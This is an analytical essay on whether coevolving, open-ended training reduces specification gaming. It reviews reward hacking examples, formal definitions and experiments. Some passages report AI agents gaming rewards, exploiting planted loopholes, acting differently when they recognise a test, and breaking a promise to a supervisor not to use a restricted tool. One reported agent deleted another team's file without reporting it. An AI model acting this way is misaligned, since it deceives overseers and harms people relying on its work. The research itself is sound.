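# Do Open-Ended, Coevolving Environments Reduce Specification Gaming Compared with Fixed Objectives?

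## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

Most machine-learning systems learn from a score. A designer writes a score meant to track what the system should do (the intended goal), and training strengthens whatever behaviour raises that score. Specification gaming is scoring well while failing the intended goal. Many researchers call this reward hacking. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe it as satisfying the letter of an objective "without achieving the intended outcome". They had collected about 60 examples by then.

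Krakovna and colleagues count the training environment and any auxiliary rewards as part of the specification, along with the main reward function, because a simulator bug can also determine which behavior scores well. In one of their examples, a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground.

Some researchers in open-ended learning and in artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in software, think specification gaming arises partly because the scoring never changes. A fixed objective scores an agent in the same way, on the same tests or the same distribution of tests, throughout training, so a loophole that raises the score early in training still raises it at the end. If rivals, tests and surroundings kept changing, fewer loopholes might last long enough for an agent to learn them. These changes can take several different forms,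 and evidence that one form reduces gaming is often weak evidence that another does.

### Specification gaming and its neighbours

The standard example of specification gaming is an agent that OpenAI trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by reward). Players take the goal to be finishing the course quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored on average 20 percent more than human players. OpenAI had assumed that points would reflect racing. The learning algorithm worked properly, and the agent did very well under its specification, which was the points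 rule.

Ten years later, the behaviour persists in language models that work as agents, at rates that vary widely between models. Gray Swan, an AI safety firm, launched a tracker in December 2026 that runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed 0.8% of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash gamed 62.8%. In one scenario, an agent that had to free space in a shared build cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

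The trend over time is less clear. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) found that violation rates generally rose from one model release to the next until GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 reversed the pattern. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, found mixed results on whether more capable models game more often. Changing the model can change the rate by a factor of nearly eighty, so we can learn very little about a training method from a comparison that also changes the model.

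Two other failures look like specification gaming from the outside. One is goal misgeneralization, in which the reward is correct but the agent learns a different goal. Researchers demonstrated this with a platform game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level.

The other is overfitting, where a system does well on a set of tests and badly outside it. Rogero describes a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues in which models meant to detect pneumonia in chest scans had instead learned to recognise scans from hospitals with more pneumonia. They did much worse on unfamiliar scans. Rogero calls this reward hacking, but overfitting seems the better label, because the scoring rule measured the right thing and the problem was the range of hospitals.

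These categories can overlap. If the training environment is part of the specification, a level where the coin never moves is arguably a bad specification too. A rough way to tell the cases apart is to keep the scoring rule and change the test cases. The coin-game agent and the scan model both lose points when the test cases change, but the boat would keep earning points on any track where targets reappear close together. More varied training cases are therefore a natural remedy for overfitting and for a coin that never moves, but it is much less clear that they help when the scoring rule rewards the wrong thing everywhere.

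### Four versions of the claim

| What changes | Typical method | What usually stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Tests or opponents | Self-play; contests between evolving populations | The rule for winning |
| Environment | Automatically generated levels or obstacle courses | The score inside each environment, and the rule for choosing environments |
| Judge | Retraining a reward model on fresh feedback | The people or rules that supply the feedback |
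| Objective | Artificial life; search for novelty | The conditions for survival and copying, or the measure of novelty |

Coevolution is training in which an agent's score depends on other agents, tests or environments that adapt to it. The most common form is self-play, where an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. As agents adapt to one another, they create a sequence of challenges that nobody wrote, called an autocurriculum. People still write the selection rule, which determines what training keeps or reinforces.

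*Metta AI*, an open-source grid world used by employees of the alignment company Softmax, combines a changing environment with a fixed reward rule. Agents harvest diamonds, convert them to energy at charging stations, and spend the energy at a "heart altar" for reward. They can also attack and rob one another, raise shields, share resources, and share in their kin's rewards. Each agent's environment changes as its neighbours learn, but a person set the rule that the altar gives reward. An agent that found an unintended way to trigger the altar would keep gaining reward until another agent happened to learn something that blocked it. OpenAI's hide-and-seek game had the same structure, with adapting teams and a hand-written rule for winning.

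Methods that change the environment also rely on a score that people specified. In the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET), environments become more diverse and complex in response to the agents' weaknesses, but POET's designers wrote the formula that scores how well a walker crosses an obstacle course. Other methods, including those in the minimax regret experiments, choose environments by regret, the gap between the best achievable score in an environment and the score the agent gets. Because regret is calculated from the score, any error in the score carries over to it. For example, if circling a lagoon earns the most points, an agent that finishes the race instead has high regret.

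When the judge changes, part of the scoring changes too. A judge is the reward model, verifier, rubric or second language model that scores another model's output. Krakovna and colleagues note that extra feedback can correct an agent's attempts to exploit errors in a learned reward model, so this version addresses gaming more directly than the first two. But agents can game the feedback too. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent learning to grasp an object that hovered between the object and the camera, which led the human evaluator to believe it had succeeded.

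The last version has no target at all. In Tierra, an artificial-life system from 1991, self-copying programs share a block of memory, and all that matters is whether a program survives and replicates. Parasites evolved, and then parasites on the parasites. Systems of this kind are meant to be open-ended, which means they keep producing new behaviours or problems with no final target. Gaming is hard to define in Tierra because its programs have no assigned task, so the claim that open-endedness reduces gaming is true almost by definition and not very useful. It becomes a substantive claim when a designer wants something in particular from such a system, and the system then has an intended goal that it can miss.

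### Reasons for hope

*Carle's Game* (Davis, 2021) expresses this hope almost word for word. Davis built a simulator of cellular automata, grids of cells that switch on and off by simple local rules, and invited others to train agents to make interesting patterns in it. The simulator covers 262,144 rule sets and always returns a reward of zero. Experimenters add their own rewards, and a crowd votes on the results. Davis observes that designing an "un-hackable" reward may take more effort than end-to-end learning saves, and suggests that a more open-ended approach can, "at least in principle", limit the part of the reward function that agents can exploit.

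Davis's own experiments show why the qualification matters. To encourage agents to create gliders (small patterns that travel across the grid), he added a reward for moving the centre of mass of the live cells. Agents that could only set the starting pattern did find gliders. Agents that could keep acting found easier ways to earn the reward. They sent waves of cells out from the edge of their zone or kept that edge flickering, and one learned to wipe the whole grid so that the centre of mass jumped. Wiping and waves together could earn ten times the reward of a common glider. Because the experiments used a fixed score in a rich world, they don't properly test any of the four versions, but they do suggest that richness alone offers little protection against specification gaming. Limiting the agents' actions did more to prevent it in this case.

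The slides *Intrinsic evolution and open-endedness* describe letting selection emerge from the same system that undergoes it as a promising direction. They also acknowledge that a system can meet the technical definitions of open-endedness and still be boring. Work on novelty search, which rewards behaviour for differing from what came before, gives a related reason to hope that open-ended environments reduce specification gaming, since there is no score for reaching the target and so no such score to game.

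Softmax, a company built around a related idea, uses its mission statement, *Align to flourish*, to contrast "organic alignment", in which interdependent individuals come to share the goal of their group's flourishing, with "hierarchical" alignment, in which one thing controls another. Its main biological example of organic alignment is cells that specialise within a body. Softmax holds that agents can learn this only in a "deeply non-stationary and open-ended environment", where every agent is trying to learn its role from the others. It plans to start with small groups in game-like simulations, treat each successful group as a larger agent, and repeat the process until the agents can align with people. The work is continuing, and Softmax's *Essays and research* lists two pieces from October 2026 by David Bloomin and Emmett Shear. Shear has conceded that the approach has its own way of failing,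 which he likens to cancer.

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*. They object to training agents as though the world were a stationary source of feedback, because deployed systems change the world they act in, and they call for test environments in which the other parties adapt. Their goal, like Softmax's, is cooperation. An agent could cooperate well with its neighbours and still exploit a faulty score, perhaps together with them, so success in either programme would only partly support the claim about specification gaming.

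### Warnings

Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, writes as a researcher in the field behind much of the hope that open-ended environments reduce specification gaming. He says nearly everyone who works with evolutionary algorithms is familiar with reward hacking. When Karl Sims rewarded simulated creatures for forward motion in the 1990s, evolution produced tall, rigid bodies that fell over. Researchers usually patch the fitness function each time they find an exploit, but they seldom report this because it happens before the final experiment begins. Lehman thinks open-ended methods could expose hidden flaws in a trained system by generating a wide range of situations, but he offers this mainly as help with unfamiliar conditions. He suggests using human judgment during evolution to address reward hacking. He also thinks it is unclear whether existing safety agendas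 apply to open-ended evolution.

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, explain why open-ended search might be harder to control. They distinguish the ideal objective (what the experimenter wants) from the explicit incentives (what the search selects for) and the agent incentives (what the resulting agents pursue). In ordinary training, the explicit incentive is nearly always a direct translation of the ideal objective. In open-ended search, a person still writes the explicit incentives, but they are often a guess about which pressures will eventually produce something desirable, much as a regulator sets rules for an economy without designing its products.

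Biological evolution, their main case study, provides mixed evidence. Selection for survival and reproduction produced human intelligence without specifying it, and humans then used birth control and pursued justice and art. Ecoffet and colleagues count much of that as good, and suggest that a designer might even want agents to outgrow the incentives that formed them. But a designer who needs the original objective carried out would see the same history as a loss of control. Their evidence on steering evolution is also mixed. Breeders made foxes tame within 30 generations, but releasing cane toads in Australia caused severe ecological damage and left the original pest problem unsolved.

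The sharpest warning comes from Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, who derive unpredictability from a definition of open-endedness. An observer builds a model from everything the system has produced up to time $t$. Let $e(t, s)$ be the error to expect when that model predicts what the system produces at a later time $s$. The system is novel if, for every such $s$, there is a still later time $u$ whose product the same model predicts worse:

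$$e(t, s) < e(t, u)$$

The system is learnable if a longer history improves prediction, so that $e(s, u) < e(t, u)$ whenever $t < s < u$. Sheth and colleagues conclude from the first condition that nobody can vouch in advance for everything such a system will make. They add that its goals may drift, making earlier alignment tests out of date, and that individually well-behaved components can settle into harmful equilibria together.

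The derivation is sound, but it proves less than it may seem to. Under the second condition, an observer who keeps watching keeps improving, so the argument is mainly against one-off tests and leaves considerable scope for continuous monitoring. It also doesn't show that open-ended systems game their specifications more often. In much of the disagreement, the two sides are addressing different questions. Davis discusses how much of a reward function agents can exploit, while Sheth and colleagues discuss how well anyone can foresee and steer the result, and a system could be both harder to game and harder to predict.

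### What a fair test needs

A direct test of the claim needs a fixed-objective control, in which the same kind of agent faces the same family of tasks while the part that would otherwise change is held fixed. Case reports lack this control. An exploit in a coevolving system shows that coevolution does not rule out gaming, but not whether a fixed objective would have done worse. A report of no exploits is no more informative without a control because, according to Lehman, researchers often patch exploits before they publish.

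The control should also get as much total compute as the coevolving arm, including the compute that arm uses for opponents, generated environments or a retrained judge. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a poorer one misses. If the coevolving agent itself has had less training, it may find fewer exploits merely because it is less skilled.

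The comparison also needs a held-out measure, a test of the intended goal that is not used in training. For CoastRunners, this could simply be the time taken to finish the course. Coevolution makes such a measure more necessary because scores against a changing opponent are relative. A steady win rate could mean real progress, but it could also mean cycling, in which agents return to old strategies as in rock-paper-scissors, or collusion, in which agents that should be testing each other raise their scores together without the intended learning. In disengagement, one side always wins, so the scores stop guiding either side's learning. A common held-out measure is generality, the share of unseen opponents or cases that one solution handles.

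Generality is also limited as evidence. It shows whether an agent has overfitted to its opponents, but an agent that hasn't can still beat every unseen opponent by exploiting a bug in the game. A high training score with a poor held-out result can come from either gaming or overfitting, so somebody has to look at what the agent did to tell which.

### Counting planted exploits

Researchers can measure specification gaming without reading every transcript by planting loopholes on purpose. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) wraps an existing text game in a mock file system that the agent can search and edit, and leaves the game's reward unchanged. The designers add exploits, each with a detector that returns 1 if an action triggers the exploit and 0 otherwise, so they can count exploit use without a human reader or a second model as judge.

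They planted four kinds of exploit across 21 games. In single-player games, the answer is in a hidden file or the source code contains a bug. Their version of Wordle, for example, accepts words that are too short and fills in the missing letters correctly. In two-player games, the agent can read its opponent's instructions or write text that the opponent will see on its next turn. Each model played five runs of three games in every environment, and a run counted as a hack if any exploit was triggered. Twelve models had an average hack rate of 17.2%, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. The source-code bugs were used most often, at 34.8%. Explicitly forbidding hacks lowered the rate, but not to zero.

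In most of the models and games where Roth and colleagues varied difficulty, hacking rose as the task got harder. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), which ran eight coding models on twenty tasks, likewise found that more of the models tended to attempt hacks on tasks at the edge of their ability. Autocurricula tend to keep agents near that edge, so an adaptive environment could close some loopholes while making agents more likely to try the ones that remain. A fair comparison would therefore have to match difficulty between the two arms, or at least report it.

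Roth and colleagues tested finished models, so their figures do not compare training in changing environments with training on fixed objectives. Their method could make that comparison if an experimenter planted the same exploits in both arms. It would count only planted exploits, though, and so would miss ones nobody anticipated, such as Davis's flickering boundary. The detectors also cannot determine intent. An agent may open a hidden file out of something like curiosity, and a weak model may trigger a bug by accident.

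Newer models may also recognise that an exploit was planted to test them. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick and admittedly tentative experiment that added one line to the prompt of an environment with a planted exploit, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 cheated in almost none of the other environments with planted exploits, but it did exploit unplanned weaknesses in an ordinary benchmark task. A low rate of using planted exploits is therefore weaker evidence than a high one, at least for models that can tell they are being tested.

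## What theory predicts

In theory, changing the tests during training should reduce specification gaming by exposing exploits. An exploit earns reward only while the tests fail to detect it. If training rewards testers (rival agents, or programs that write test cases) for making agents fail, some testers will eventually find a test that exposes the exploit, and that test will spread because it makes agents fail. The exploit then stops earning reward, so it disappears from the agents' behavior.

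This argument holds in some settings, but it depends on assumptions about the score, the testers' rewards and what the testers can find. A small example shows where each assumption matters.

### A worked example

Suppose an honest agent passes 90% of tests, for a score of 0.9. An exploit fails every test that exposes it and passes all the others, so if a share $q$ of the tests expose it, it scores $1 - q$. The exploit beats honest behaviour as long as

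$$1 - q > 0.9,$$

which means until $q$ passes 0.1.

Under a fixed objective, $q$ is constant. If 5% of the tests expose the exploit, it scores 0.95 and takes over permanently, but if 15% do, it scores 0.85 and never spreads. A fixed test set can therefore be adequate. Adaptive testers improve on it only when the designer's tests fall short of the threshold and better tests exist. If no available test can expose the exploit, $q$ stays at zero and the exploit takes over permanently, however hard the testers search.

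The threshold depends on how often honest behaviour succeeds. An agent that honestly passes only half its tests will prefer the exploit until half of all tests expose it. This may partly explain why Roth and colleagues found more hacking on harder tasks, and it is a problem for autocurricula, which raise the threshold by keeping tasks difficult. Penalties lower the threshold. If the agent loses a point when the exploit is exposed, instead of earning nothing, the exploit scores $1 - 2q$ and the threshold in the original example falls to 0.05.

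Even when testers can find the exploit, it may not die out. Suppose a tester earns a point each time an agent fails, but loses $c$ points by using a test that exposes the exploit instead of an ordinary one, perhaps because the exposing test is worse at catching honest mistakes. If a share $x$ of agents use the exploit, the exposing test earns $x$ extra points, so testers favour it only while $x$ is greater than $c$. Once the exploit is rarer than that, testers go back to ordinary tests, $q$ drops below 0.1, and agents again gain by using the exploit. The two sides balance at $q = 0.1$ and $x = c$. With $c = 0.05$, one agent in twenty still uses the exploit at the balance point, and real populations may cycle around it without settling. According to the exposure argument, then, exploits should become rare, but they should die out only if something keeps the old tests in use.

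### Why new opponents do not repair a flawed payoff

All of this assumes that the score falls when a test catches the exploit. In many of the standard cases it doesn't. In CoastRunners, for example, the scoring rule itself awarded the boat points for circling the lagoon.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. They compare two reward functions, a true reward that captures the intended goal and a proxy that the designer actually uses. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the total reward that a policy $\pi$ (a rule for choosing actions) can expect under each. The pair is hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

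$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Two rewards are hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise one reward while lowering the other. If no such switch exists, the rewards are unhackable, and raising the proxy reward can never lower the true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable if the robot can only choose to clean each room or not. This second proxy becomes hackable if the robot can also act at random. Cleaning the attic half the time earns 0.5 under both rewards, while cleaning the kitchen every time earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward, so the two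 rewards rank these policies in opposite orders.

Skalse and colleagues prove in general that, over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may act at random), two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The proof is easiest to follow for policies that can make a random choice at the start and then stick with the result. An unhackable pair must agree on the best and worst policies, so mixing those two in every proportion gives a series of policies that runs from worst to best under both rewards. Any other policy matches one mixture under the true reward and one under the proxy. If those two mixtures differ, a mixture halfway between them beats the policy under one reward and loses to it under the other, which makes the pair hackable. The two mixtures must therefore be the same for every policy, so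 both rewards rank all policies identically.

Considering only policies with near-optimal proxy scores, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't avoid the impossibility result. Considering only a finite list of policies does avoid it, because a useful unhackable proxy then nearly always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrected the original condition for this exception, which now requires that the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state) not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for instance, a proxy that scores them differently either ranks them as the true reward does or reverses the ranking. The paper also gives a similar impossibility result for agents that train inside a learned model of the world, but without a guarantee for finite lists. This second result matters for environments that a neural network generates.

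From the learner's side, each opponent is part of the environment. It affects what happens after each action but doesn't change the reward rule. Skalse and colleagues assume nothing about how the environment responds to actions, so their theorem applies to each new opponent as it did to the last. A new opponent may make one exploit harder to carry out. It may even happen to remove every situation in which the proxy and the true reward disagree, since whether two rewards are equivalent depends on the environment. But a reward rule that gives points for hitting targets instead of finishing a race will still do so against any opponent.

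The definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A single pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if training would never reach either of them, and a washing-up robot that could in principle solve climate change counts as a problem. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the standard clearly too restrictive and asks for a definition under which hacking occurs only when the true reward falls below a threshold. Because nearly all proxies are hackable, the theorem can't be used to predict which ones will cause trouble. Skalse and colleagues conclude that a designer has to limit the available policies or control the optimisation. Changing opponents could conceivably control the optimisation by steering training away from bad policies, but whether they do has to be tested empirically.

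### The score inside and the goal outside

The survey *Coevolutionary Principles* (Popovici, Bucci and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes internal measures, which influence the course of evolution, from external measures, which the experimenter uses only to monitor progress. An agent's win rate against the current population is an internal measure, while a held-out measure of the intended goal is external. Nothing in the algorithm ensures that the two rise together.

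In coevolutionary search, a solution concept is the rule that determines which candidates count as solutions, given the outcome of every candidate on every test. Ficici (2004) developed the idea in a doctoral thesis, *Solution Concepts in Coevolutionary Algorithms*. The choice of rule isn't obvious, because one candidate can do better than another on some tests and worse on others.

In the worked example, honest behaviour scores 0.9 on both ordinary and exposing tests, while the exploit scores 1 on ordinary tests and 0 on exposing ones. Four common solution concepts treat the exploit differently, even if exposing tests cost the testers nothing extra:

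| Solution concept | What counts as a solution | Which behaviour qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Best average | The highest mean score over the tests | Honest, once more than 10% of tests expose the exploit |
| Best worst case | The highest score on a candidate's least favourable test | Honest, by 0.9 to 0 |
| Nash equilibrium | Strategies for agent and tester from which neither gains by switching alone | Honest, with at least 10% exposing tests |
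| Pareto front | Every candidate that no other equals on all tests and beats on at least one | Both, because the exploit does better on ordinary tests |

A designer who keeps the whole Pareto front to preserve variety therefore keeps the exploit too, even though the table includes the test that exposes it. Ficici argued that an algorithm can also implement a different solution concept from the one its designer intended. It may then work as built and still converge on the wrong solution. Coevolution can fail in this way as well as through errors in the payoffs.

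None of the concepts in the table corrects for errors in the payoffs. If the scoring rule also gives the exploit a score of 1 on the test meant to expose it, the exploit beats honest behaviour on every test and wins under all four concepts.

### Testers with nothing to gain

The same change removes the testers' incentive to expose the exploit. In the worked example, the exposing test earned its tester extra points because agents that used the exploit failed it. If the rule counts the exploit as a pass, the exposing test earns no more than an ordinary one, whatever share of agents cheat. Selection then no longer favors exposing tests, so they become common only by chance, and they disappear if they also lower the tester's score.

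A second boat in CoastRunners would illustrate this. If each boat keeps its own points, a rival loses nothing when the other boat circles a lagoon, so training doesn't reward it for interfering. If the boat with more points wins, the exploit hurts the rival, which can respond by blocking the lagoon or circling one of its own. Copying the exploit is likely to be easier, and in self-play it happens automatically because the rival is a copy. Both boats then circle lagoons, and each wins about half the time. A rival rewarded only for keeping the other boat's score down would probably learn to block the lagoon, as the exposure argument predicts. But the blocked boat would then look for the next best place to collect targets, because finishing the race still earns no more than it did before.

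Automatic level designers that select for regret have a similar problem. An agent that earns the maximum possible score through an exploit has zero regret, so the designer switches to levels where the agent has not yet perfected the exploit. The minimax regret theorems guarantee good worst-case regret, but that guarantee does not rule this out.

The exposure argument therefore works for one kind of exploit, where the scoring rule is right but the tests have gaps. For example, an agent that memorises its opponent's favourite opening will lose to a new opponent, and the designer wanted to penalise losing. When the scoring rule itself is wrong, theory gives little reason to expect that changing the tests or opponents will help.

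### The opposing prediction

More recent theory suggests that varied training could increase specification gaming. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

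The Price equation, which biologists use to track how selection changes a trait, is a simple way into this kind of reasoning. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies it to a small simulation with a finite set of prompts and answers. Each answer $a$ to a prompt $x$ has a trait score $s(x, a)$, for example 1 if it shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't. Let $T_t$ be the average trait score at step $t$, and let $\omega_t$ be the factor by which that training step multiplies an answer's probability. Then

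$$T_{t+1} - T_t = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega_t, s).$$

A trait spreads when the answers that carry it gain probability faster than average. If 20% of answers carry the trait and a training step makes each of them 10% more likely, the trait rises to 22%. Under the equation, a trait can spread even if it didn't earn the reward. In the simulation, the reward curve was the same in every setting, but how the trait's frequency changed depended on the setting, so a reward curve alone can't show which traits are spreading.

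The equation is this simple because it assumes that each answer's trait score stays fixed throughout training. This is reasonable for a visible trait such as politeness, but much less so for reward-seeking, because a model can write the same answer for different reasons at different points in training.

To see where variety and fixed compute come in, consider a simplified race, separate from the model of van der Weij and colleagues, between a local trick that works in one environment and a general strategy that works in all of them. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a strategy only when the agent happens to try it. With a standard policy-gradient method, a rare strategy that the agent tries with probability $p$ grows at a rate of about

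$$\frac{dp}{dt} = k p^2,$$

where $k$ combines the learning rate with the strategy's advantage in reward. Growth is very slow at first and then sudden. Starting from $p_0$, the strategy takes off after a time of about $1/(k p_0)$.

If the same training is divided equally among $n$ environments, the local trick gets $1/n$ of the training and takes off after time $n/(k p_0)$. Every environment reinforces the general strategy, so its take-off time doesn't change. If the agent starts by trying the trick once in 100 attempts and the general strategy once in 10,000, the general strategy takes off first only with more than 100 environments. With enough environments, training ends before the trick takes off.

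*Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, has the same pattern. In that model, enough diversity makes reward-seeking dominate by the end, however unlikely it is at the start. The boundary between cases where it dominates and cases where it doesn't is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

The calculation assumes that a general strategy transfers perfectly between environments, that a trick doesn't transfer at all, and that both have the same advantage. Real strategies transfer partially. More importantly, solving tasks honestly is a general strategy too, so the calculation applies equally to it. Variety by itself favours generality, which is what supporters of open-ended training want from it. Honest work and reward-seeking differ in how they score where the grading is flawed.

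### Reward-seeking and the exposure argument

Reward-seeking and specification gaming can each occur without the other, as examples in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) show. The CoastRunners boat gamed its specification without seeking reward, since it had no concept of reward. A coding model, by contrast, might consider hard-coding the answers to its tests but refrain because a grader would probably notice. That model is seeking reward without gaming its specification, and it behaves as intended as long as it expects someone to check.

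This causes trouble for the exposure argument. Go back to the worked example and add an agent that can recognise which tests would expose it. It behaves honestly on those and uses the exploit on the rest, so it scores

$$(1 - q) + 0.9q = 1 - 0.1q,$$

which beats the honest score of 0.9 for every $q$ below 1. The threshold at 0.1 has gone. An agent that recognises only 90% of the exposing tests still comes out ahead until about 53% of all tests expose the exploit. Adaptive testers would have to make their tests hard to recognise as well as numerous. Peralice's experiment with Fable 5.2, which cheated far less after a line in the prompt said that the environment was a benchmark, suggests that the worry isn't hypothetical.

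Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) made the best measurements of reward-seeking so far in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. A reward-seeking model and an honest one behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing, so they changed what the model believed about its grader. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on synthetic documents such as news articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred some feature $f$, while another authority $D$, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. They used documents instead of stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the prompt or suspect a test.

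In a companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues define the grader gap as the difference in how often the two copies produce the feature:

$$\text{grader gap} = \mathrm{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \mathrm{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

Here $G_f$ means the documents describe a grader that prefers $f$, and $D_{\neg f}$ means the other authority prefers its opposite. A large positive gap means behaviour follows the grader. The design is good because if the documents merely made the feature more salient, that effect would appear in both copies and largely cancel out.

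They applied the method to checkpoints (copies saved partway through training) of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused run with no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations and three harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the models' preference between them changed comparatively little.

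The larger effect came in a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, and then turned out to need it to finish the task.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

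The 87% is close to the late checkpoint's rate before any fine-tuning, so the documents do not explain it. The large change is the drop to 9% when the model believed that honesty was rewarded. Both sets of documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate, probably because all of them drew attention to honesty.

Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on models with known dispositions. They trained three models, one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short Python tasks, each model showed its largest gap in favour of the authority it was trained to please. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to game its rewards had an average gap of 86 points on one style feature, compared with 33 for the original. The gap changed much less in a reward-gaming version of another model, Kimi K2.5.

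Højmark and colleagues argue that widening the training distribution alone may not remove reward-seeking. The usual fix for a bad proxy is to add cases where the proxy and the goal diverge, but a model that correctly predicts how it will be graded will score well on those cases too. Their experiment doesn't test this argument. The late checkpoint had more reinforcement learning than the early one and was presumably more capable. Because the comparison doesn't vary the number of environments while holding compute fixed, it can't separate the effect of variety from the effect of more training.

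It has even less to do with coevolution. Bronson Schoen, one of the paper's co-authors, has said that its models were "almost certainly not trained with any multi-agent training". The trend may also not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers, but did not find it. Olmo's training may have been too light to produce the effect, or the effect may have come from something particular to o3's training. A much more direct test of the prediction would be to train the same model with the same compute on a few environments and on many, then compare the grader gaps.

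## Experiments comparing changing opponents or tests with fixed ones

Since 1990, researchers in evolutionary computation have compared populations of programs evolved against tests or opponents that adapt to them with populations evolved against tests or opponents that don't. These experiments vary the tests or opponents, not the number of environments. The researchers measured which population ended up with better programs. None of the experiments counts exploits, so their relevance to specification gaming depends on why the worse programs were worse.

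### Sorting networks and their parasites

A sorting network sorts a list using a sequence of comparisons fixed in advance. Each step compares the numbers in two given positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. Designers want as few steps as possible. For lists of 16 numbers, the best known network had 65 steps in 1962 and 60 by 1969. Networks are unusually easy to check, because one that correctly sorts every list of 0s and 1s will sort any list. For 16 inputs, that takes $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ tests.

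Hillis (1990), in *Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, evolved populations of 65,536 sorting networks with between 60 and 120 steps each. He seeded them with the 32 steps that open most of the shortest known networks. In the control runs, he scored each network by the share of inputs it sorted correctly, estimated from a random sample, and produced the next generation from the better half of the population. The objective was fixed because the samples always came from the same distribution. Progress usually stopped after a few hundred generations, when a few designs had taken over the population. The best network from these runs had 65 steps.

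Hillis noticed that most of the tests had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between networks. For example, a network that fails on 1% of all inputs will pass all of 15 random tests about 86% of the time, and it then scores the same as a perfect network.

He therefore let the tests evolve too. Each "parasite" was a group of 10 to 20 tests at one point on a grid, and its score was the number of those tests that the network at the same point failed. When a flawed design became common, tests that revealed its flaw also became common, and the design lost its advantage. These runs showed no sign of getting stuck even after tens of thousands of generations. The best network had 61 steps, one more than the record.

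This roughly fits the exposure argument, but the evidence is weak by later standards. The figures of 65 and 61 are the best results from each method, and Hillis didn't report how often either method did well. The runs with parasites also went on for longer, although each generation needed less computation because a few well-chosen tests were enough. Hillis also tried varying the tests over time and from place to place without evolving them, but he described only the evolved tests in detail, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the tests adapting and how much from their merely changing.

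### Deceptive tests for cellular automata

Pagie and Mitchell's *A comparison of evolutionary and coevolutionary search* reports a much better controlled experiment, with 100 runs of each method and the same number of test evaluations in every run. The programs were cellular automata, each a ring of 149 cells that hold either 0 or 1. All the cells update together, and each cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its three neighbours on either side. Within 320 steps, every cell should hold whichever digit was more common in the starting pattern. This is hard because each cell's update depends on only seven cells.

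Evolution tends to find three strategies of increasing sophistication. A default strategy always gives the same answer and is right about half the time. A block-expanding strategy also has a standard answer, but switches if the starting pattern contains a long enough block of the opposite digit, which then grows until it fills the ring. Long blocks of 1s are more common in patterns with more 1s, so this shortcut is right for 55% to 72% of patterns. Particle strategies send signals along the ring that interact when they meet, and they are more accurate still. The best one known was right 86% of the time.

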